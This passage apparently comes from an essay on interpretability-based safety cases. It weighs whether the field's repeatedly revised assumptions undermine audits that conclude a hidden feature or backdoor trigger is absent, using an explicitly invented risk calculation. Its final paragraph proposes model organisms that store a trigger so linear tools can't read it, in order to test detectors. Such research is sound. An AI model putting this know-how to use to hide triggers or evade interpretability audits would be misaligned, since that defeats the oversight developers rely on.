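The 80% in this example is invented, and the field's history might seem to justify a lower figure. Researchers have revised or reopened all five founding assumptions within six years, so the current ones may not last either. Philosophers of science call a similar argument about scientific theories the pessimistic induction. If researchers were 50% confident in the assumption, the risk after one clean scan would be about 2.3% instead of 1.2%.

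But the five revisions aren't independent failures, because the assumptions depend on one another and many of the same people proposed them. Olah and colleagues had also called their claims speculative, so the corrections are weaker evidence about assumptions with better support. Some revisions also made networks look easier to understand. Othello-GPT's representation of the board turned out to be simpler than its discoverers thought, and Cammarata now considers neurons much more readable than he once did.

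Defenders of the field can also reply that researchers mostly refined the assumptions instead of discarding them. For instance, features may have several dimensions, but they often still combine by addition, and the neurons identified as curve detectors still respond to curves.

A safety case can rely on these assumptions much more when it claims that researchers found something than when it claims that something is absent. Most of the field's causal experiments kept their value when the theory around them changed, but a small refinement to the theory can reveal a place where nobody had looked. The discovery of absorption, for example, showed that a latent can have the right label and still fail to activate on whole groups of cases where it should. An auditor who had taken the latent's inactivity to mean the feature was absent would have been wrong in those cases, even though the original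 assumption was nearly right.

The record doesn't give a specific probability that today's assumptions hold. Developers can get better evidence by building model organisms designed to violate those assumptions, for example by storing a trigger in a way that linear tools can't read. In the illustration, raising the detector's catch rate from 20% to 60% when the assumption fails would lower the remaining risk to about 0.8%, a slightly larger reduction than raising the rate from 90% to 99% when the assumption holds.
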